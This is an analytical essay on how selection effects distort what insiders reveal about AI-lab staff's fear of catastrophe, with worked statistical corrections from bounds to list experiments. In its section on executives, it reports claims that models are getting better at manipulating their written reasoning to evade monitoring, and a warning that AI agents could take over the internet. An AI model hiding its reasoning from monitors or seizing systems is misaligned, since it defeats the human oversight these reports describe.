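Insiders' reports about their colleagues can depend on which insiders are asked. Suppose a lab has 100 employees in a safety-minded group, where 80% are worried, and 900 in other teams, where 10% are worried. Overall, 170 of the 1,000 employees, or 17%, are worried. Suppose also that people know only colleagues in their own part of the company. If a reporter hears only from the safety-minded group, those informants will say that about 80% of their colleagues are worried. A pollster who questions a random sample of the whole staff will get answers that average about 17%, the correct figure.

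Now suppose that every worried employee refuses to take part. A survey that asks people for their own opinion would find no worry at all. If it asked about colleagues instead, the 20 calm people in the safety-minded group would report that most of their colleagues are worried, and the 810 calm people elsewhere would report that about a tenth are. Their answers would average nearly 12%, which is more than two-thirds of the true share of worried employees.

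Real circles overlap, and well-connected employees belong to many of them, so a real lab would give messier results. A more serious difficulty is that people often know how their friends vote but may have no idea what probability a colleague gives to extinction. It might work better to ask about behaviour, such as how many of the ten colleagues an employee talks to most have said that AI could kill everyone. Galesic's team could also check its forecasts against the election results. A lab would have to check its answers against an anonymous survey of the same staff, and a trustworthy survey would make the social-circle question largely unnecessary.

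The September posts are not a social-circle poll, because nobody chose the informants at random. A journalist could still easily use the method by asking every source how many of their ten closest colleagues would disagree with them.

### Hubinger's estimate and the views of senior staff

In his post, Hubinger makes a claim about his colleagues and separately gives his own estimate, a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade. Unlike most such statements, his estimate specifies both an outcome and a time frame. Spread evenly over ten years, 10% is about 1% a year.

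The estimate is about systems that don't exist yet. Hubinger clarified that he considers today's models low risk and worries about future ones that become far more capable by repeatedly improving themselves, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. So someone who works with current models every day and finds them harmless hasn't necessarily seen anything that contradicts him.

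Hubinger still works at Anthropic, so readers can't attribute his estimate to a former employee's bitterness. He also leads the company's alignment science team, which made it awkward for him to admit that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. But people who choose a career in alignment are usually worried already, so his estimate is a poor guide to what engineers outside alignment think.

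Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a similar figure, at least 10%, and called it "ridiculously high" in one of the video testimonies that Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, collected from current and former lab researchers. In Reuters' report on the project, which the Jerusalem Post ran as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, participants insisted that their fears were sincere and not marketing. The videos are fairly good evidence that the fears are sincere, but they can't show how common they are, because Palisade wanted to warn the public and had little reason to film researchers who weren't worried.

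Marks's claim that concern rises with seniority would explain why so many of the named insiders are senior, but he did not say why it rises. Senior people may know more about unreleased models and failed tests, or they may have joined early, when nearly everyone working on AGI thought it would transform or end the world. A survey could separate these explanations by comparing early employees who never became managers with senior people hired last year. If information causes the worry, the senior people hired last year should be worried too.

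Founding a lab selects for particular beliefs even more strongly. In 2015, few people would have started a company to build AGI if they thought it was impossible or were certain it would kill everyone. That leaves people who thought it was achievable and dangerous enough to matter, but safer in their own hands than in someone else's. Founders' estimates of the risk should therefore cluster somewhere between negligible and near certain, regardless of the evidence.

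A commenter under the post about irresponsible companies noticed that employees at many labs hold the last of these beliefs. They think their own company will use its power better than whoever would replace it, and most of them must be wrong.

The post also explains how hiring can produce sincere but convenient beliefs. Suppose the true risk of some project is 10%, and candidates' estimates are spread evenly between 0% and 20%. A company that hires only people who put it below 5% will have staff who believe, on average, that the risk is 2.5%. None of them is lying, and the company hasn't changed anyone's mind. A company that hired only the other candidates would have equally sincere staff with an average estimate of 12.5%.

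Success can reinforce the beliefs of people who rise at AI labs. Lambert observed that many deep insiders bet on AI's progress before almost anyone else and have been right "again and again". He thinks this leads them to overestimate what will happen once AI improves itself. He thinks working among people with a "religious energy" also distorts their judgement. An insider could answer that a good forecasting record is normally a reason to listen to someone. Both points have some force, because correctly predicting how quickly models would improve is evidence about whether they will kill anyone, but only indirect evidence.

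### Executives in public

Executives rarely stay quiet about AI, so the main selection effect is on what they say. Investors want to hear that the company will make a lot of money, regulators that it can be trusted, and recruits that the work matters. Some of the best recruits also want to hear that their employer is afraid of what AI could do.

In January 2026, Dario Amodei published a 38-page essay that SiliconANGLE (2026) described as critical of AI "doomerism". He complained about exaggerated warnings that used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", but also wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023. By 12 September he was calling for an immediate slowdown. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quoted his worry that in 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet,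 possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Sam Altman began to sound more cautious in July, after the Hugging Face break-in. Axios reported that he called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare. In September he said he agreed with Amodei. So did Elon Musk, whose company sells Anthropic a lot of its data centre capacity.

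In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), gave more technical detail than either chief executive. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". OpenAI checks its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out before they answer, and Pachocki reported that this was becoming less reliable. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down. He called for "extreme caution". He gave no probability of catastrophe and did not mention extinction, though he wrote about keeping humans in control of the future.

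Mark Zuckerberg of Meta acknowledged "novel safety concerns" in a July 2025 letter about "personal superintelligence", but he wrote mostly about what the technology would do for individuals. The letter came more than a year before the others called for a slowdown.

### Two readings of the executives

Critics think the warnings are good for business. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya responded to Amodei's September essay by accusing him of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, then called for blocking sales of the most advanced chips to China, which would hold back some of the company's competitors. Describing a product as frightening also makes it sound powerful, and both companies were preparing to sell shares.

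Alex Bores, a New York legislator, made a more specific complaint in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He said that technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. This is a stronger reason to doubt OpenAI's enthusiasm for regulation than to doubt its executives' fear, because someone can be afraid of AI and still oppose outside audits.

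Coxon believes the reverse, that executives tone down their fear in the press "to sound sensible". Amodei's January essay suggests why they might, since he dislikes warnings that sound like science fiction and would try not to give one. His September example was a takeover of the internet, a disaster most readers would expect to survive. Executives also have a political reason for restraint. The day after Amodei called for a slowdown, The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* quoted President Trump complaining that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns.

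But the private fear can't be entirely secret. Amodei had already put the odds of a civilisation-wide disaster at 10–25%, and Coxon told Mills that serious leaders were on record as expecting "the potential for human extinction". The gap Coxon noticed is probably in tone and emphasis. An executive may give the same probability in public and in private but sound far more upset in private.

The companies' actions don't clearly favour either reading. Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These promises require some sacrifice. OpenAI also held back a powerful model in September, but both companies released new models that month. Nolan reported that OpenAI began training a system significantly more powerful than its best public model on 28 August, nine days before Pachocki published his essay. Geoffrey Irving, who has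 worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies' version of pacing was "don't speed up a lot".

Continuing to train models doesn't show that an executive thinks the risk is low. He might put it at 20% and continue because he is sure that a rival would build the same system anyway. Pachocki offered a version of that reasoning. He thought the best argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them for defence against other AI, though he warned against letting it become an excuse for recklessness. His decision to continue is therefore better evidence of what he expects competitors to do than of how dangerous he thinks the technology is.

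The contrast with Meta is a problem for the simplest version of the marketing theory. Meta also wants investors to believe in its AI and the best researchers to join it, so if talk of catastrophe were just good advertising, Zuckerberg should have used more of it. The theory could still be right if such warnings only help companies that already have a reputation for caution. But Anthropic has that reputation largely because of what its founders believed when they left OpenAI, long before they had shares to sell to the public.

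## Correcting for the filters

Statisticians have several ways to estimate the views of people who do not speak out, sign open letters or answer surveys. Each relies on an assumption about those missing views, and with lab data the result usually depends more on that assumption than on what insiders said.

### Assuming nothing about silent people

The most cautious method, which the economist Charles Manski proposed in 1989, assumes nothing about how silent people would have answered. An analyst calculates the result as if all of them would have said no, then as if all of them would have said yes. These two figures are called worst-case bounds, and the true figure must lie between them.

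Of the 182 researchers whom Field and colleagues invited, 20 named automated AI research as a top risk and 157 gave no interview. If none of the 157 agree, the share among everyone invited is 20 out of 182, or 11%. If all of them agree, it is 177 out of 182, or 97%. The general formulas are:

lowest possible share = share among those who answered × response rate

highest possible share = lowest possible share + nonresponse rate

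The gap between the bounds equals the nonresponse rate, which was 86% here. Inviting a hundred times as many people would not narrow it unless a larger share of them responded. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 15% of those invited responded, and half of the respondents gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or a similar outcome, so the bounds are 7.5% and 92.5%. But if a lab persuaded 90% of its staff to answer a survey and 30% of the respondents were worried, the bounds would be 27% and 37%, which is narrow enough to be useful.

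Worst-case bounds can be much wider than a survey's usual error. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) examines a *New York Times* election poll whose callers tried to reach more than 113,000 voters and interviewed 1,532. The newspaper reported a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points. The paper's proposed formula, which allows for the voters who didn't answer, gives a margin of about 49 points, though election polls are rarely that wrong. The statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys in 1953 and gave them up because the results were so conservative, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). Pollsters can compare their figures with election results and learn how far off they usually are, but nobody has ever been able to do that for a survey of AI lab staff.

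Dominitz and Manski recommend the midpoint of the bounds to anyone who must give a single number. For the interviews that is 54%, which can be wrong by at most 43 points, whereas the 80% found among participants could be wrong by as many as 69. The midpoint is not very informative about researchers, which fairly reflects how little can be learned from the interviews about the people who declined.

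An analyst can narrow the bounds by assuming a bit more. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes a "vast middle ground" between assuming nothing and assuming enough to get a single figure. One such assumption, which is probably true, is that people who declined an interview about self-improving AI were no more worried about it than those who accepted. If so, the share among everyone invited is between 11% and 80%.

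Even an assumption that mild can produce wrong estimates. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) used a survey by Norway's statistical agency, which asked a random sample of adults about their work during the spring 2020 lockdown. Of those invited, 47% took part, but government records showed the jobs and pay of everyone, including those who did not take part. The worst-case bounds put the share of people employed before the lockdown between 30% and 83%, and the true figure was 57%. The researchers then assumed that people who were less willing to take part differed from the rest in one consistent direction, which they inferred from the data. This made the bounds much narrower, but they missed the true figure for all six outcomes checked.

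### What the signatures imply

Worst-case bounds are too wide to be much use for an open letter. Trask counted 9.8% of Anthropic's employees among the first-day signers of "Pacing the Frontier", so if every signer meant it, support at the company was between 9.8% and 100%.

A sensitivity analysis is more informative. Instead of settling on one value for an unknown quantity, an analyst tries several and shows how the answer changes. If only supporters sign, and each supporter signs with probability *q*, then:

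share who support the letter = share who signed / *q*

| Chance that a supporter signs (*q*) | Support at Anthropic (9.8% signed) | Support at OpenAI (3.3% signed) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 33% |
| 20% | 49% | 17% |
| 50% | 20% | 7% |
| 100% | 10% | 3% |

If half of the letter's supporters at Anthropic signed it, then 20% of the staff supported it, but if only a fifth of supporters signed, the figure rises to 50%. Both signing rates are reasonable guesses, since many employees may not have seen the letter by the first evening.

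Reading across a row, support is three times as high among Anthropic's staff as among OpenAI's, but this comparison is valid only if *q* was the same at both companies. It may have been higher at Anthropic, because the company said in its endorsement, which Mowshowitz reproduced, that its chief executive had signed. The organisers may also have known more people there. If 30% of supporters signed at Anthropic and 10% at OpenAI, support was 33% at both.

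The formula also assumes that nobody signed the letter without supporting it. If 2% of the people at Anthropic who didn't support it signed anyway, the estimate at *q* = 20% falls from 49% to 43%. This affects the estimate less than the uncertainty about *q* does.

Supporting the letter does not require believing that catastrophe is likely. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed but said he did not know whether slowing AI down would ever be necessary, only that it would be negligent to have no plan for doing it. Other employees may expect catastrophe and have refused to sign because the letter was too mild. Estimating how many employees are worried therefore takes two more guesses, one about supporters and one about everyone else. Suppose that 60% of supporters and 20% of everyone else at Anthropic put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. Then 40% of the staff do if support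 is 49%, and 28% do if support is 20%. Guesses of 30% and 10% give 20% and 14% instead, and all four results are compatible with the same number of signatures.

An outsider could estimate *q* by privately asking a hundred randomly chosen employees whether they agreed with the letter and whether they had signed it, but anyone able to run that survey could ask about the risk directly instead.

### Reweighting by role and seniority

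If researchers are a fifth of a lab's staff but three-quarters of a reporter's sources, an analyst can give each researcher less weight and everyone else more. Pollsters routinely do this with age, sex and education.

A hypothetical reporter has 24 sources at a lab, 18 of them researchers and six in other jobs. Fifteen of the researchers are worried (83%), and so are two of the others (33%). Overall, 17 of the 24 are worried, or 71%. But researchers make up only 20% of the lab's staff, so the reweighted figure is 20% of 83% plus 80% of 33%, or 43%.

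Reweighting corrects for the reporter having met too many researchers, but not for the possibility that worried researchers were more willing to talk than calm ones. If worried employees were ten times as likely to talk as their calm colleagues, among both researchers and other staff, the formula for the speaking ratio implies that only 33% of the researchers and 5% of the others are worried, or about 10% of the whole staff. In that case, reweighting would have removed less than half of the error.

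Reweighting works only when the people who speak resemble the silent people in the same category, and fails when people's opinions affect whether they speak. In the Norwegian survey, it sometimes increased the error. Among people offered the largest reward for taking part, the survey overstated job losses by 2.1 percentage points before Dutz and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, schooling and immigration status, and by 4.6 points afterward.

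The available lab data would barely support a correction. Many signers on the copied list of *Pacing the Frontier* give only their employer, and many others give the title "Member of Technical Staff", which is used by people working on pretraining, security, robotics and infrastructure. The labs also don't publish how many people they employ in each role or at each level. An outsider can see that chief scientists and co-founders were very likely to sign, but can't calculate what share of ordinary engineers did.

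### Heckman's model and its missing ingredient

In the 1970s the economist James Heckman developed a way to model opinion and speech together. One equation describes what people think and another describes whether anyone hears from them. The model allows the two to be related in ways that job title and age can't explain, for instance because fear makes people talk. In its simplest form:

average worry among those heard = average worry among all staff + *ρ* × *σ* × *λ*

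Here *ρ* is the correlation between worry and readiness to speak, from −1 to 1, and *σ* measures how widely worry varies among the staff. The last term, *λ*, depends on the share of staff who speak. It is 0.8 if half do and 2.7 if only 1% do.

Suppose staff rate their worry from 0 to 10, with an average of 3, a *σ* of 2 and a *ρ* of 0.5. If half of them answer a survey, the average answer will be 3.8. If 1% of them talk to reporters, those people will average 5.7. The staff and the link between worry and speech are the same in both cases, so the averages differ only because a smaller share of staff talk to reporters.

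An outsider sees only the 5.7 and has to estimate the average for the whole staff from it without knowing *ρ*. Doing so reliably requires a factor that changes whether people speak without changing what they believe. Suppose a surveyor picks employees at random and offers half of them money to answer. Without the money, 20% answer and their average worry is 5. With it, 40% answer and the average is 4.5. The two groups must have started with about the same opinions, so the drop means the people who answered only because they were paid are less worried. Using the model to extend this trend to those who would not answer even for money gives an average of about 3.4 for the whole staff.

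No lab has run such an experiment, so an analyst would have to look for a natural one. Lifting a gag clause is one candidate, because it changes who speaks. The Upjohn Institute reported that US state laws weakening nondisclosure agreements made reviews of employers more negative. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, found a similar effect in the press. Affected companies received more coverage than comparable ones, and its tone became more negative. The additional articles were mostly about legal problems and corporate responsibility, and most of the increase was at large companies that journalists already followed.

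The state laws make good natural experiments because legislators did not pass them in response to a change of opinion at any one company. OpenAI's decision to stop tying equity to non-disparagement agreements is much less useful. It came during a scandal about those agreements, soon after prominent safety researchers resigned, and both events could have made staff more worried as well as freer to speak. Lifting such a clause also mainly frees former employees, so it reveals little about current ones.

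A share sale is a slightly better candidate, since employees who have sold their stock have less to lose by criticising the company. It would be safer to compare people who were allowed to sell with people who weren't than to compare those who sold with those who didn't, because people who think the company is heading for disaster have an extra reason to sell. If a lab let everyone hired before 1 January sell and nobody hired later, people hired in December would probably hold much the same views as those hired in January, but could speak more freely. Even then, sudden wealth might change what people think about their employer, and two months of recruits at one lab would probably produce too few public statements to compare.

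A correction can be wrong even with the right factor. The Norwegian survey had an excellent one, a randomly assigned chance of winning a payment card worth about $110. Using it, Heckman's model estimated that 83% of adults had been employed before the lockdown. The true figure was 57%, and the worst-case bounds allowed no larger error.

### Early answers, late answers and refusals

Dutz and colleagues think the model failed because people had at least two reasons for not taking part. Some saw the invitation and decided the reward was too small, and others never saw it. People who took part only because of the larger reward tended to have earned more before the lockdown than those who would have taken part for nothing. People who answered only after a reminder tended to be worse off than those who answered promptly. An analyst who looked only at the people swayed by the reward would have guessed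 that the half of Norway that didn't answer was well off, while one who looked only at those who needed a reminder would have guessed that it was poor.

A popular shortcut treats late respondents as stand-ins for people who never respond. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) develops a formal version, which compares people who answered easily with people who answered after more effort and projects the difference onto those who never answered. This works only if people who never answer are a more extreme version of those who answer late, and the studies of company surveys gave reason to doubt that.

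The 2012–2013 survey of AI experts shows how strongly opinion can drive refusal. Müller and Bostrom, who ran the survey and reported it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), pressed 28 non-respondents to answer. Three did, including two highly cited AI researchers. The two expected human-level AI earlier than their group's average, which did not support the suspicion that sceptics were staying away. But Müller and Bostrom also quoted the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, who said that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire", so further reminders would not have added his opinion to the average.

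Comparing early and late responses works even less well for letters than for surveys. Late survey respondents can still say no, but everyone who signs a letter agrees with it, so late signers can't show how many of their colleagues disagree. If the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" after the first day were more junior or more often anonymous, that might still suggest who was hesitating.

A lab survey could avoid some of these problems by randomly varying both the reward and the reminders. The later version of *Selection in Surveys*, by Dutz and colleagues, describes a model that treats people who decline separately from people who never notice the invitation. On the Norwegian data, the model came closer to the truth than the other methods did, and its bounds were narrower.

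### What Arthur Andersen's collapse revealed

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) presents a way to estimate how much fraud is never exposed, following the same team's earlier research on who blows the whistle.

Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large American public companies until late 2001, when the accounting scandal at its client Enron destroyed it. Its other clients all had to find new auditors, and those auditors, along with journalists and investors, had strong reasons to search the clients' accounts. The researchers looked only at frauds that had begun before the scandal, which the extra scrutiny could not have deterred. They found no sign that Andersen's clients had been more dishonest than other companies before the scandal.

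If fraud had been equally common in both groups, any difference in how much came to light must be due to the scrutiny. University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds* quotes Dyck as saying that investigators found three times as much at Andersen's former clients. On the assumption that the scrutiny exposed everything there, the share of frauds that normally come to light is:

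detection rate = rate of exposed fraud at other companies / rate of exposed fraud at Andersen's former clients

Dyck and colleagues estimated that 33% of corporate frauds are detected (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%) and that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year (7% to 14%). These are alleged frauds, since companies almost always settle such cases out of court.

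The detection rate varied with the type of misconduct, from 29%, for frauds that auditors exposed, to 52%, for cases that led to enforcement by the securities regulator. The method's errors mostly make detection look more common than it is. If some of the former clients' frauds stayed hidden, or if Enron also increased scrutiny of other companies, the share of fraud that normally comes to light is even lower than a third.

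An equivalent for AI labs would be an event that revealed the opinions of one group of employees, whether or not they wanted to speak, for reasons unrelated to how worried they were. Suppose a court in a copyright case made a lab hand over every message from the team that collects its training data, and the messages showed that 20% of the team had told colleagues they feared a catastrophe. If 2% of the people on similar teams had said so publicly, about one worried employee in ten normally speaks up. Fifteen public warnings at that lab would then imply about 150 worried employees.

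The messages would have to date from before the case. An auditor's search can't change whether a company cheated in 1999, but an investigation into AI risk could easily make employees more worried, or more careful about what they write. For the same reason, the Hugging Face break-in is a poor substitute for Andersen's collapse. It made insiders more willing to talk, but it also gave them a new reason to be afraid.

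The groups compared would also have to be similar. Andersen's clients resembled other large companies closely enough for the method to work. Anthropic's staff may well differ from OpenAI's in how worried they are, so what forced disclosure revealed at one lab might not hold at the other. Two teams within a single lab would probably make a better comparison, provided neither was a safety team.

### Letting employees hide their own answers

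A surveyor can sometimes reach employees who are afraid to answer truthfully. Two techniques let these employees give truthful answers without revealing what any one of them thinks, even to the surveyor.

In a randomised response survey, each employee privately tosses a coin before answering the question "Do you think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe?" Employees who get heads say yes whatever they believe, and those who get tails answer truthfully. If 60% of the answers are yes, about 50 percentage points come from employees who got heads. The other 10 points come from the half who got tails, so about 20% of that half, and presumably of the whole staff, think the chance is at least 10%.

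A manager who saw one employee's "yes" would learn little, because two-thirds of the people who said yes don't hold the belief. But a "no" must be truthful. At a lab where employees would be embarrassed to admit they aren't worried, the surveyor could instead have each employee roll a die and answer "yes" on a one, "no" on a six, and truthfully on any other number, so that neither answer would reveal for certain what an employee believes.

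This protection makes the results less precise. If 300 employees answered directly and truthfully and 20% said yes, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points. With the coin, it would be about 11 points, and matching the direct question's precision would take six times as many people.

In a list experiment, the surveyor randomly divides the staff into two groups and shows one group four harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work". The other group sees the same four and a fifth, "AI is likely to cause a catastrophe". Employees report only how many statements they agree with. If the first group agrees with 1.90 statements on average and the second with 2.15, the difference of 0.25 means that about 25% agree with the fifth statement. The surveyor has to choose harmless statements that few employees would all agree with, because anyone who agrees with all five reveals their opinion.

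List experiments are even less precise. If the number of statements people agree with typically varies by about one from person to person, a five-point margin of error would take roughly 6,100 respondents, more than the 5,567 people LinkedIn listed at Anthropic in July 2026. A list experiment there could perhaps show whether hardly anyone is worried or half the staff are, but not whether the share is 20% or 25%.

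Both techniques reduce the temptation to lie, but neither helps with people who don't answer the survey. They also work only if employees understand and trust the protection, and a coin flip won't reassure an engineer who suspects that the company records every keystroke.

### Reading a new resignation or leak

Most readers have only news stories to rely on, but they can still estimate how much each one should change their view of lab staff as a whole.

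It helps to first identify what an insider is claiming, because a complaint that management skipped a test can be checked against records, while a warning about extinction may be evidence of what other staff believe.

Suppose that three employees resign in one month from a hypothetical lab of 5,000, and each publicly warns of extinction. The denominator is all 5,000 employees, since any of them could have done the same. The reader then has to guess how often worried employees would make such a statement and how often calm ones would. Calm employees would almost never give an explicit warning of extinction, but they may give a vague farewell as often as worried employees do, in which case the farewell is no evidence either way.

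Say that a worried employee has a 0.2% chance of resigning with such a warning in any given month. If 5% of the staff are worried, that is 250 people, and the lab should produce one warning every two months. If 30% are worried, that is 1,500 people and three warnings a month. Assuming that employees decide independently, the chances of different kinds of news are:

| Explicit warnings in a month | If 5% of staff are worried | If 30% of staff are worried |
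|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 5% |
| At least one | 39% | 95% |
| Exactly three | 1.3% | 22% |

Three warnings are about 18 times as likely at the more worried lab as at the calmer one, which would be strong evidence. Knowing only that somebody has resigned with a warning is much weaker evidence, because that is just 2.4 times as likely at the more worried lab. A month without warnings is 12 times as likely at the calmer lab, but no newspaper reports it, so readers who update on every resignation and never on the quiet months will become too sure that the staff are alarmed.

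The three warnings may also not be independent. If the other two employees resigned because the first one's post reached millions of people, much as several insiders spoke up after Coxon's post, the warnings are closer to one event than three.

The speaking rate matters even more. Suppose the reader thinks a worried employee's monthly chance of resigning with a warning is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.2%. At the higher rate, a lab where 5% are worried would also average three warnings a month, while one where 30% are worried would average 18. Averaged over both rates, the chance of seeing three warnings is about 12% at the first lab and 11% at the second. Uncertainty about how readily worried people speak is therefore enough to reduce evidence of 18 to 1 to almost nothing.

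The denominator for a leaked memo is every memo the leaker could have chosen. If a lab has 10,000 memos, a leaker who wants one that expresses a fear of catastrophe will probably find it whether there are ten or 500, and the public will read much the same story.
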